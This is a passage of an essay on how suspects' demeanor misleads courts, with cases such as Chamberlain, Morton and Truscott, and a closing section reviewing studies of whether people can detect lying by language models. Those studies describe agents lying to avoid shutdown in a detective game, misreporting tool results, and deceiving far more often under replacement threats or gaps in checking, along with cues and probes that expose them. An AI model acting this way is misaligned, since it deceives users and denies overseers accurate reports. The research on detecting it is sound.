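Physical evidence undermined the case against the Chamberlains. The supposed spray of baby's blood under the dashboard was sound-deadening material from the car factory. A jacket that Lindy had always said Azaria was wearing turned up in 1986 and helped explain why nobody had found dingo saliva on the jumpsuit underneath. The couple received pardons in June 1987, according to The Conversation's *Azaria Chamberlain inquest*. An appeal court quashed the convictions the next year, and in 2012 another coroner found that a dingo had taken Azaria.

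Morling blamed overconfident scientists, not the police, for the errors at the trial. He thought Lindy's inability to explain the supposed blood in the car had probably been disastrous for her credibility. The bad science could also have made her demeanor look worse, because jurors who believed the blood was there may well have seen her composure as a murderer's coldness.

Morling also relied on demeanor, but in the couple's favor. He thought Lindy would have had to be a "consummate actress" to kill her daughter and return to the barbecue minutes later looking calm. He watched both parents testify and was not convinced that either was lying. These reasons are weak too, since some killers can stay calm. His better reasons were that Lindy was away for only five to ten minutes and that another camper reported hearing the baby cry after Lindy returned.

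### Too calm in Texas, too upset in New York

Michael Morton, a supermarket manager in Texas, left for work early on August 13, 1986. Later that day a neighbor found his wife, Christine, beaten to death in their bed. Morton was a reserved man who showed little emotion in front of the sheriff's officers, and they soon decided he was the killer. At his trial in 1987, the neighbor testified that Morton had cut down Christine's marigolds within days of the murder. The prosecutor also had a note in which Morton complained that Christine had fallen asleep on his birthday, and a medical examiner's estimate, based on her stomach contents, that she had died before he left for work.

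A man might cut down his dead wife's flowers because he is glad she is gone or because he can't bear to look at them. The authorities had much better evidence, which they did not give to the defense. The couple's three-year-old son had told his grandmother that a "monster" had hurt his mother while his father was out. Neighbors had seen a man park a green van near the house and walk into the woods behind it.

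In 2011, after Morton had served almost 25 years, DNA on a bandanna found near the house identified another man, Mark Norwood. Juries later convicted Norwood of murdering Christine and a second woman, whom he killed in 1988 while Morton was in prison.

Police in Peekskill, New York, suspected 16-year-old Jeffrey Deskovic partly because he was so upset after his classmate Angela Correa was raped and murdered in November 1989. He went to her wake three times, and police thought this was too much grief for a boy who had not been close to her. He had also been absent from school around the time of the attack. After hours of questioning, he falsely confessed.

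DNA tests before the trial showed that the semen was not Deskovic's, but the jury convicted him. In 2006 a search of a DNA database led to the real killer, who was by then in prison for another murder. Deskovic had spent about 16 years in custody.

### Steven Truscott and evidence that someone could check

Steven Truscott's conviction also rested partly on his conduct after a murder, though others could check some of that conduct. In June 1959 Truscott, aged 14, gave his classmate Lynne Harper a ride on his bicycle near Clinton, Ontario. He said he dropped her at a highway, looked back from a bridge and saw her get into a gray car. Searchers found her body two days later. Police thought details of his account were deceptive and quickly arrested him, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Steven Truscott Case*. A jury found him guilty of murder and he was sentenced to hang, but the government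 later changed the sentence to life imprisonment.

According to the case summary *Steven Truscott*, one of the four main parts of the prosecution's case was conduct that supposedly showed a guilty conscience. Prosecutors said, for example, that Truscott had lied about seeing the car, since nobody could have seen it from the bridge. But a police reconstruction had shown that he could have seen it, and the defense did not learn of this until decades later. New evidence also discredited the pathologist's claim that Harper's stomach contents proved she died while she was with Truscott.

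The Ontario Court of Appeal acquitted Truscott in 2007 but did not declare him innocent. Slaw's *Truscott Decision Released* (2007) quotes the court as saying that a reasonable jury could still convict, but that an acquittal would "clearly be the more likely result" of a new trial.

An impression that a boy seemed too calm is harder for the defense to answer than a claim about what someone could see from a bridge, which can be tested on the bridge.

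Guy Paul Morin, another Ontario man, was tried for murdering a nine-year-old neighbor. *The Myth of the Appropriate Response to Trauma* (Leonetti, 2023) recounts that several witnesses at the trial called his demeanor abnormal. An investigating officer said he had not seemed concerned enough for someone who lived so close to her. DNA cleared Morin in 1995. A public inquiry then criticized the demeanor evidence as "easy to allege, difficult to disprove" and easily influenced by other officers' impressions.

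### Three assumptions about grief

Leonetti, a law professor, argues that people who treat a suspect's reaction as evidence of guilt make three assumptions:

1. There is a normal way to react to a tragedy.
2. People who react differently do so because they are guilty.
3. Police, prosecutors, witnesses and jurors can tell a normal reaction from a fake or callous one.

Research on bereavement gives good reason to doubt that calm after a death is a sign of guilt. In 1989 the psychologists Camille Wortman and Roxane Cohen Silver challenged the belief that everyone who suffers a loss becomes intensely distressed. George Bonanno and colleagues later followed 205 older Americans from before a spouse's death until 18 months after it. Nearly half showed little depression at any point. Only about one in ten followed the pattern most people expect, becoming depressed and then recovering.

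These results do not show how people look on the night of a murder, because the participants were older, most of the deaths were not violent, and the researchers measured depression months later. But if reactions vary this much after an ordinary death, they probably vary after a sudden killing too. People in shock may go numb, and some may concentrate on practical tasks because they can't yet take in what has happened.

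Autism can also make an honest person look cold or evasive. Autistic people may show less emotion in their faces, avoid eye contact or respond in unexpected ways. In an experiment by Alliyza Lim, Robyn Young and Neil Brewer, 1,410 observers watched recorded interviews with autistic and non-autistic people. The observers rated the autistic people, who were telling the truth, as more deceptive and less credible.

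Cultures differ in how much emotion they expect people to show. In 1997, an American jury convicted the British au pair Louise Woodward of killing a baby, and some commentators thought jurors had mistaken her British reserve for coldness. Leonetti points out that this explanation assumes a British jury would have read her correctly. People from the same culture may share an idea of how grief should look and still be wrong about what a particular person feels.

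The second assumption doesn't account for how many innocent people may also react oddly. Even if guilty people reacted oddly somewhat more often, most suspects who seemed strangely calm could still be innocent, just as most witnesses who seem to be lying may be honest.

Leonetti says there is no reliable way to estimate how much an odd reaction raises the likelihood of guilt. Her stronger claim, that demeanor has no meaningful connection with guilt, is harder to defend. She cites a 2001 study by Aldert Vrij and Samantha Mann in which police officers could not tell which relatives were lying in televised appeals about missing people. But observers did much better in the later study of such appeals described above. That study's sample probably made the task too easy, but its result is still a reason not to say that the connection is zero.

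Even when a suspect is callous, others may not see it. Leonetti cites research by Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke in which offenders with psychopathic traits were about twice as likely as others to get parole, possibly because they were better at acting remorseful. If so, officials who look for sincere emotion could be favoring some of the people they should worry about most.

### How an early impression steers a case

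Police can reasonably investigate someone because of an odd reaction, since they need a starting point and husbands do sometimes kill their wives. The danger is that the first impression affects which evidence they look for and how they interpret it.

In Austin, a security guard saw Christopher Ochoa and his roommate drink a toast to Nancy DePriest, who had recently been raped and murdered at the restaurant where she worked. The guard found this suspicious and called the police, and the two men became the main suspects largely because of the toast. Ochoa falsely confessed, pleaded guilty and implicated his roommate. DNA evidence and a confession from the real killer eventually cleared them.

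A detective who suspects one person may stop following leads to others, as seems to have happened with the green van in the Morton case. The detective may also interpret the suspect's later behavior as signs of guilt, taking crying as acting and a lack of tears as coldness. Investigators who expect lies, as experienced ones tend to, are especially likely to conclude that a suspect is lying.

Witnesses can also change how they describe a person's demeanor. Cameron Todd Willingham escaped a 1991 house fire in Texas that killed his three daughters. Leonetti reports that one neighbor thought he was so hysterical that he seemed to be acting, while another said he did not appear excited or concerned. A police chaplain had comforted him and later said he had seemed too much in control. The journalist David Grann found that some witnesses described Willingham as devastated at first but became more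 critical after investigators began to suspect arson.

Texas executed Willingham in 2004. Fire scientists have since rejected the methods used to conclude that he set the fire, though his guilt remains disputed. Leonetti says his demeanor first made him a suspect. Grann's account suggests that the mistaken arson finding also changed how people remembered his grief. An impression of someone's demeanor and a forensic mistake can reinforce each other.

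Experiments support parts of this explanation. Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had previously called a match, but told them the prints came from a well-known mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their answers. The sample is tiny, but such suggestions may sway judgments of grief even more, since fingerprints are easier to compare and an examiner can look at them again.

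Leonetti also describes an experiment by Amy Bradfield Douglass and colleagues in which people watched a recorded interrogation of a suspect who was either emotional or flat. Viewers had learned beforehand that both reactions were normal, but still thought the flat suspect was more likely to be guilty. First impressions can also persist despite strong evidence of innocence. In research by Porter and ten Brinke, mock jurors who had convicted a defendant with an untrustworthy-looking face changed their minds less than half of the time, even when the new evidence included DNA pointing to someone else.

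### The dispute over Robert Roberson

Robert Roberson, who is on death row in Texas, may or may not be innocent. In 2002 he took his unconscious two-year-old daughter, Nikki, to a hospital in the town of Palestine and said she had fallen out of bed. Hospital staff and a detective found his lack of emotion suspicious. Doctors diagnosed shaken baby syndrome, a pattern of brain injury attributed to violent shaking, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2003. He was diagnosed with autism in 2018.

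Roberson's lawyers say Nikki died from illness and an accidental fall, and that the doctors never properly considered other causes. The detective who led the investigation now believes Roberson is innocent. The state's lawyers have argued that Nikki had injuries from blows as well as shaking, and that witnesses said Roberson had hurt her before. They deny that the conviction depends on outdated science.

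Roberson's autism could explain why he seemed so unemotional at the hospital. That removes one reason for thinking him guilty, but it does not show that he is innocent. The court still has to decide what caused Nikki's injuries.

Texas's highest criminal court stopped Roberson's execution in October 2025 and told the trial court to reconsider the evidence. On December 4, 2026, KTBB's *Roberson’s lawyers push for new hearing* reported that no dates had been set for an evidentiary hearing. His lawyers had just told the court about another Texas shaken-baby case, in which the charges were dismissed in September.

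Other courts have reached different conclusions about similar convictions. A Georgia court ordered a new trial for Danyel Smith in July 2026, but a Tennessee judge refused one to Russell Maze in October (Gerst, 2026, *Judge denies new trial to Russell Maze*).

### What these cases cannot show

Exonerations are an unusual sample. Most of the innocent people in these cases were cleared because DNA survived, the real killer was found, or someone spent years reexamining the evidence. An innocent person whose case had none of these may still be in prison. Researchers will also probably never hear about cases in which police suspected a strangely calm relative but dropped the matter the next day.

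Each conviction involved other serious errors. Prosecutors used false blood evidence against the Chamberlains, Deskovic falsely confessed, and Morton's lawyers did not receive important evidence. We can't tell whether any of these people would have gone free if everyone had ignored their demeanor. Morton's birthday note and the estimated time of death might have been enough to convict him.

Leonetti gives no count of wrongful convictions involving demeanor evidence. The National Registry of Exonerations, which records American cases, has standard categories for causes such as false confessions and mistaken identifications but not for demeanor, so its totals can't provide that count. Even a full count would not show how often judging a suspect's reaction misleads police, because it would leave out the times when their suspicion was correct.

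Suspicion based on demeanor is sometimes correct, as it was with Diane Downs. In 1983 she drove her three wounded children to an Oregon hospital and said a stranger had shot them. One of them died. Police and doctors distrusted her because she seemed strangely unemotional, and she later chatted cheerfully about the shooting in interviews. One of her surviving children identified her as the shooter. People remember cases like this because the odd behavior fits the guilt so well, but innocent parents who behave just as strangely don't make headlines.

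### Whether courts should exclude the evidence

Leonetti proposes that courts presume evidence of a suspect's reactions to be inadmissible. A witness could not say that the suspect's behavior seemed guilty. The witness also could not describe the suspect as cold, because jurors would draw the same conclusion themselves. The prosecution could use the evidence only if it had some special relevance to the case.

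She argues that American courts apply the wrong standard. A psychologist who wanted to testify that a man's calm pointed to guilt would have to show that the method was reliable, and could not. A detective can tell the jury that the man seemed not to care, because courts treat this as an ordinary observation. Jurors may give this testimony extra weight because it comes from a detective, although it has not passed any scientific test.

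She also argues that prosecutors can do without this evidence. If the rest of the case is strong, they don't need it, and if the rest is weak, a strange reaction should not secure a conviction. This argument is persuasive for very strong and very weak cases, but in cases between these, several modest pieces of evidence together might prove guilt. The better reason to exclude it is that nobody knows how much weight a strange reaction deserves, and jurors are likely to give it too much.

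The rule would be hard to apply to actions. When Cynthia Sommer stood trial in California on a charge of poisoning her husband with arsenic, prosecutors told the jury that she had partied and got breast implants soon after he died. Later tests found that he had not died of arsenic poisoning. Her spending and social life were weak evidence of whether she had killed him, but they went beyond her demeanor. Some acts after a death, such as hiding a weapon, are strong evidence, and courts would need to distinguish them from acts that only seem inappropriate.

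Canadian courts have tried a less strict approach. In *R. v. Trochym (S.)* (2004), the Ontario Court of Appeal said judges should admit evidence of a person's reaction to news of a killing only "with caution". In *R. v. Trotta* (2004), quoted in the legal blog post *Demeanour Evidence* (2016), the same court said the circumstances must make the evidence "sufficiently unambiguous" about a relevant state of mind. If judges took this test seriously, they would exclude much of this evidence, since calm and distress are nearly always ambiguous. But the test leaves the decision to judges, who may share the usual beliefs about grief.

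Warning jurors would be a weaker remedy. Leonetti favors a warning mainly when jurors have probably already noticed the defendant's behavior. The experiment with the flat and emotional suspects suggests that a warning might not help much even then.

Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr would restrict what jurors may infer from watching a defendant in court, while Leonetti's rule would also cover testimony about how the defendant behaved before the trial. Excluding that testimony seems justified when its only point is that an innocent person would have reacted differently. But if the rule applied to both sides, it might also hurt the defense, since the campers who thought Lindy Chamberlain's grief was genuine could not have said so in court.

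Rules about trial evidence can't protect suspects who never go to trial. Police in Virginia noticed David Vasquez, an intellectually disabled man, in 1984 after neighbors called him "creepy" and said he showed too little interest in a local murder. He falsely confessed and accepted a conviction to avoid the death penalty. Ochoa pleaded guilty for the same reason. To prevent cases like these, police would have to treat an odd reaction as a reason to look for evidence, and keep investigating other suspects until they found that evidence.

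## Whether people can tell when a language model is lying

People misread the faces and voices of the suspects in these cases. A language model has neither, but its answers can be confident or hedged, warm or curt, direct or evasive, and people consider this style when deciding whether to trust the model. Style is the closest thing a model has to demeanor. It is entirely in the wording, so a transcript preserves all of it, unlike a witness's demeanor, most of which is lost in a transcript.

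Few experiments have tested whether people can use this style to catch a model lying. In the most direct one, people did about as well as they usually do with human liars, although the style contained much better clues than the ones they used.

### Lies, errors and roles

Suppose a language model that can operate other software tries to download a file and gets a message that the file doesn't exist. If it then reports that the download succeeded, it has misreported information it had been given, and most people would call that a lie. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a battle because it learned the wrong year has made an error. If someone tells a model to play a thief who denies the theft, the denial is part of a role.

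*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) distinguishes human writers' lies from their errors by what the writer believes. A statement is deceptive if it misrepresents the writer's belief, whether or not the statement is true. Someone who thinks the Sun goes around the Earth, but writes that the Earth goes around the Sun to look educated, is being deceptive even though the sentence is correct.

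Lying means saying something one believes is false, and this definition is harder to apply to a model because nobody can ask it what it believes and simply trust the answer. A workable substitute is to ask whether the model represents the statement as false. The evidence might be a tool result that contradicts the statement, or a different answer that the model reliably gives when it isn't under pressure to say otherwise. Style could help expose only statements that the model represents as false. If a model has learned the wrong year for an event, there is no reason to expect it to word its answer differently from a correct one.

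Statements that a model makes while playing a role are harder to classify, and most experiments involve role-play because the researchers tell the model to deceive. Research on people has a similar weakness, since the people who lie in a typical experiment also do so at a researcher's request. But a student who denies taking money from a wallet knows whether she took it, while a model playing a guilty chatbot has only an instruction saying that it is guilty.

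### Two suspects and an off switch

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, a detective game that visitors played at an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about a fictional crime. The researchers allowed one agent to lie and told the other always to tell the truth, but didn't tell the player which was which. The player could ask each agent up to four questions and then chose one to shut off.

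Both the truthful agent and the deceptive one had instructions to persuade the player to keep them running. The deceptive agent was allowed to lie but could tell the truth whenever that was more convincing.

Over three days, visitors finished 415 games and picked the liar in 235 of them, or 56.6%. Luck is unlikely to explain a result this far above 50% over that many games, though the players' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 52% to 61%.

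Picking the liar out of a pair is easier than judging one speaker alone, so this figure is not directly comparable with the usual 54%. An observer with the average ability found in experiments on human liars (a d′ of 0.24) should pick the liar from a pair about 57% of the time, which is almost exactly how often the players did.

Asking more questions didn't help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 46.7% in a story about a villain impersonating a superhero to 59.9% in one about an offensive email sent from a festival's account, but the differences between the three stories could be due to chance.

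### Why accusing an agent did not help

In 37% of the games, the player accused an agent outright, for example by telling it that it was lying. These players were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the others. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the accusers had already made up their minds, and that the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly. The truthful agent's instructions also gave it every reason to deny guilt, so the player could learn very little from a denial.

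Accusing may not have made players worse, however, since they chose whether to accuse, and those who were already confused may have been more likely to do it. The gap is also just small enough to be due to chance. Still, it fits the earlier experiment in which police officers wrongly accused honest suspects more often after watching accusatory interviews.

Asking about specific facts, such as times and access logs, didn't help either. Players who did this were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rest. With human suspects, checking facts works much better than watching for signs of nervousness, but in those cases the questioner has some evidence to check the answers against. Here both agents knew the facts of the case and the player had no independent evidence, so asking about the logs only produced another account that the player couldn't check.

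### The signs that players missed

The researchers then tested a simple statistical classifier on the same games. It used only four features of the agents' replies and had no information about what either agent had claimed. It picked the liar 75.6% of the time.

| Average per reply | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Hedging words, such as "perhaps" | 0.19 | 0.36 |
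| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |

The most useful of the four signs was that the deceptive agent turned questions back on the player three times as often. Hedging was the second most useful. Length was the least useful, but always picking the agent that used fewer words would still have been right in 60.8% of games.

None of this would stand out in a single reply. About 70% of the deceptive agent's replies contained no hedging words. The classifier did well by adding up small differences over several replies and comparing the two agents.

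The comparison is a little unfair to the players. The researchers trained the classifier on about 330 games each time, labeled with the right answers, and tested it on the rest, while the players at the festival knew only the rules. People also usually deal with one model at a time, without an honest counterpart for comparison. If the signs follow the same bell curves as before, a classifier this good with pairs would be right about 69% of the time with a single agent.

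A useful next experiment would be to tell players about the questions and hedges and let them try again. Training people to catch human liars has little effect because the signs are so weak. The signs here are stronger, so training might help more, at least while models keep lying in the same way.

The signs that a language model is lying may not stay useful for long. The game used one older model, GPT-4.1, with three stories in one language, and nobody recorded the participants' ages or experience with chatbots. The signs may also reflect how GPT-4.1 plays a guilty suspect more than how models word lies they weren't asked to tell.

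### Other tests with people

Researchers who study lying by models often use another model as the observer. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of the party game Mafia, in which some players have to conceal that they are the killers, and guessed who the killers were. This doesn't show whether a person would have recognized the killers.

An experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, did use people. Online workers read transcripts of an AI assistant at work and said whether its behavior was suspicious. The transcripts came from three collections:

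| What the deceptive assistant did | Readers' accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| Posed as a tutor while steering the user toward a risky act, such as clicking a strange link | 77.8% | 64% |
| Argued for wrong answers to factual questions | 73.3% | 67% |
| Carried out an office task while secretly doing something harmful | 43.8% | 67% |

The first two results are much higher than 54%, but about two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so a reader who called every transcript deceptive would have done nearly as well on the second collection. The readers could also search the internet, which would have exposed some of the wrong answers regardless of the assistant's style. In the first collection, the researchers made the honest transcripts by cutting off real conversations before any deception and having another model write the rest. Readers may have noticed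 only that these transcripts contained no odd requests.

On the third collection, readers did worse than guessing. They tended to catch misconduct that resembled everyday fraud, such as manipulating social media, and to miss errors such as a wrong amount in a routine allocation. To catch a wrong amount, a reader has to compare each action with the instructions, and the assistant's tone doesn't help. Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong, because the researchers labeled a transcript honest if the harmful task was not completed, which could include failed attempts.

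### Believing an adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people believed a model, which is slightly different from whether they could spot a lie. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments the adviser was a model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. Some advisers argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and others argued for the wrong one.

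In one experiment, nobody told the participants whether their answers were right. In the fifth and last conversation, about a question participants had been unsure how to answer, advisers that had been wrong every time persuaded 89% of participants, and those that had been right every time persuaded 90%. In a later experiment, the last question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and advisers that had been wrong every time still talked 48% of people out of that answer.

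When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, that 48% fell to 21%. They could then see that the adviser was unreliable, but they still couldn't tell whether it was lying. In the first experiment, participants who had dealt with a consistently wrong adviser rated two explanations on a seven-point scale of likelihood. They gave an average of 5.7 to the adviser having made honest errors and 5.9 to someone having told it to mislead them.

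People did resist falsehoods somewhat when they knew the subject. In two of the experiments, the first conversations were about questions that participants had answered confidently. Advisers who disagreed with participants in these conversations won 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for a falsehood. This fits Levine's view that listeners catch lies mainly by knowing enough about the circumstances.

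A fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers who typed their arguments. The humans persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while the model persuaded 78% and 63%. False arguments seem easier to spot when they come from a person, but the difference between the 32-point gap for humans and the 15-point gap for the model could be due to chance.

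The human advisers' sincerity made no overall difference. Those arguing against their own earlier answer persuaded 48% of people, and those defending it persuaded 50%. If typed arguments don't show whether a person means them, a model's arguments probably don't reliably show it either.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reported a similar result for persuasion in an earlier comparison of two models with people who were paid for persuading others. Only one model did better than the humans when arguing for correct answers, but the models' advantage was more consistent when they argued for wrong ones.

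### Whether the signs carry over

Research on people gives reason to doubt that the classifier's four signs would work outside the detective game. The classifier would be much more useful if they did.

Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to write arguments for particular statements, in German and in English, and recorded what the writers believed. They then looked for the signs that earlier research had linked to lying, such as vague language, hedging and fewer first-person pronouns. These had almost no relation to whether writers believed what they were arguing. In older collections of English texts, a few signs were weakly related to lying, but they differed between collections. Software that did well on some of those collections performed close to chance on the new texts.

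The researchers suspect that many earlier successes came from quirks in how people collected the texts. That may be too pessimistic about lies in general. Someone who argues for a view they don't hold has less to invent than someone with a false alibi, so a reader may have less to notice. But the detective game is also a single collection of texts, and its signs of lying have not been tested this way.

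A second experiment suggests that a model's lies can look quite different in another setting. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) used software trained to tell true personal stories from invented ones. They asked people and Meta's Llama 3.3 model to rewrite stories so that the software would misclassify them. Each had up to ten attempts and received the software's classification after every one.

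| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story pass as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People could rewrite a story to look either more or less true to the lie-detection software, but the model made almost every story look truer, even when told to do the opposite. When the researchers asked the model only to paraphrase, with no mention of lying, 35% of the invented stories passed as true after one rewrite. Anyone who uses a chatbot to tidy up a false statement may therefore also make it look more honest to such software.

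In the detective game, GPT-4.1 hedged and dodged when it was lying, while Llama's rewritten lies read like the truth. These results are compatible, because a guilty suspect under questioning has something to dodge, unlike a model polishing someone else's story. The models and observers also differed, since Pfründer and colleagues tested what fooled one piece of software rather than what would fool a person. Still, someone who learned to watch for hedges in the detective game would probably have missed most of Llama's rewritten lies.

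### Why a model's manner may be worth less

A witness's demeanor is weak evidence of honesty partly because honest people can look like liars. With language models, the larger danger may be that false answers sound as convincing as true ones.

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may not notice when an answer is false. Candussio and colleagues cite research showing that this training can favor agreeable answers over truthful ones. Sincere-sounding answers presumably get better ratings whether or not they are right, so training may teach a model to sound sincere all the time. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

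People also seem to start with a high level of trust. In the fourth experiment, when the adviser disagreed with a participant in the first conversation, GPT-5 won 83% of the time and human advisers 50%, even though the model had no track record yet. Participants mostly realized they were talking to an AI, and its messages were about four times as long as a person's, so they may have mistaken fluency or length for knowledge.

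A model's style is also easy to change. The company running a chatbot could probably remove most of the signs in the detective game by instructing the model not to hedge or answer a question with a question. A new version of the model might lose those signs without anyone intending it.

A popular language model talks to many people in much the same manner, so agreement among a million users that it seems honest would be no better evidence than agreement among jurors who all watched the same witness.

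### Why a model may be easier to catch

There is also a good case for the opposite view, although most of it has little to do with style. Developers can produce thousands of known lies from a single model and learn from them, whereas a court has no such collection for a witness. The classifier in the detective game had this advantage and did far better than the players. However, these lies are told on request and may not resemble other lies.

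Anyone can also ask a model the same question in many new conversations, where it has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Human liars keep their stories simple and remember what they said, but a model that invents details may invent different ones each time.

Asking a question repeatedly does seem to help detect a model's errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer 191 hard questions 20 times each. In about 70% of pairings of a question it got right with one it got wrong, its answers agreed more closely on the question it got right. But an honest model's wording and details vary too, so differences between answers are weak evidence of lying, and a lie that follows from a standing instruction could be the same every time.

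A third advantage is that researchers can examine a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses patterns in these numbers, much as the classifier in the game used patterns in the wording.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six small models whose internal workings are open to anyone. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and the probes used the model's activations to identify which kind each argument was. On the smallest models, which have about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, the probes did no better than guessing. On models with 7 billion or more, they were right 70% to 80% of the time, and accuracy passed 90% on a version trained to reason step by step.

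If the trend continued, probes would work better on the much larger models that people use. But the researchers doubt that arguing for a wrong answer on request is real deception. A probe might be detecting the request, or the fact that the argument is for a false answer, and neither would reveal a model that misled someone without being asked to. When the researchers removed the most useful pattern and trained the probe again, it found another, and in some models they could repeat this nearly 100 times. The signal may be spread widely through the model, or the probes may be detecting many different features of a bad argument.

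Even a probe that correctly classified 90% of lies and 90% of honest answers would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare. If one answer in 100 were a lie, about 92% of the answers it flagged would be honest. A customer using a chatbot over the internet normally has no access to its activations, so only the company running it could use a probe.

### Logs, incentives and opportunities

The English judges who distrust demeanor start with contemporaneous documents. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is the log of its actions and their results. If the log contains a message that a file doesn't exist and the agent reports downloading it successfully, a reader can see the contradiction without judging the agent's tone.

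*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models in this way. It gave agents 1,532 tasks from fields such as medicine, finance and aviation safety, and counted an agent as deceptive if its report or actions misrepresented information it had received. This separates lies from errors fairly well, because an agent that never saw the right information can't have misreported it.

Another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared the reports with the facts. Volunteers checked 100 of its decisions, and their combined verdict agreed with it 97% of the time. The few disagreements were mostly about whether an agent had quietly left something out. The model and the volunteers could still have made some of the same mistakes, but they disagreed much less than the jurors in the Edinburgh mock trials, who had all watched the same witnesses.

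The judges' other main test is inherent probability, which includes what each person had reason to do. Xu, Yu and colleagues ran every task twice, once in a neutral version and once with something added that might encourage deception: a threat of replacement, a reward, a gap in the checking, or a conflict between honesty and another goal. On tasks that involved reporting the results of tool use, OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol was deceptive 2.2% of the time in the neutral version and 36.8% of the time in the version with the addition.

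Knowing which situation the agent was in is therefore far more useful for judging whether it lied than an impression of its manner. If people detect lies from models about as well as they detect lies from each other, an impression that the agent was lying would raise that 2.2% to only about 2.7%.

A model's past honesty did not reliably predict its later honesty either. On long tasks with many steps, Grok 4.5 was deceptive 3% of the time under neutral conditions, one of the lowest rates among the nine models, and nearly 100% of the time under the other conditions. Someone who had used it only for routine work would have had good reason to trust it and no warning that it would become deceptive.

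Logs have the same limits as other documents. An agent's own summary of its work is like Wynne's WhatsApp message about his share of the profits, which was written at the time but by the party whose account was in doubt. A log that the surrounding software makes automatically is better evidence. Many chatbot conversations leave no such log, because the model has only answered a question. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can't learn much from how the answer sounds, and has to look it up elsewhere or ask a pharmacist.
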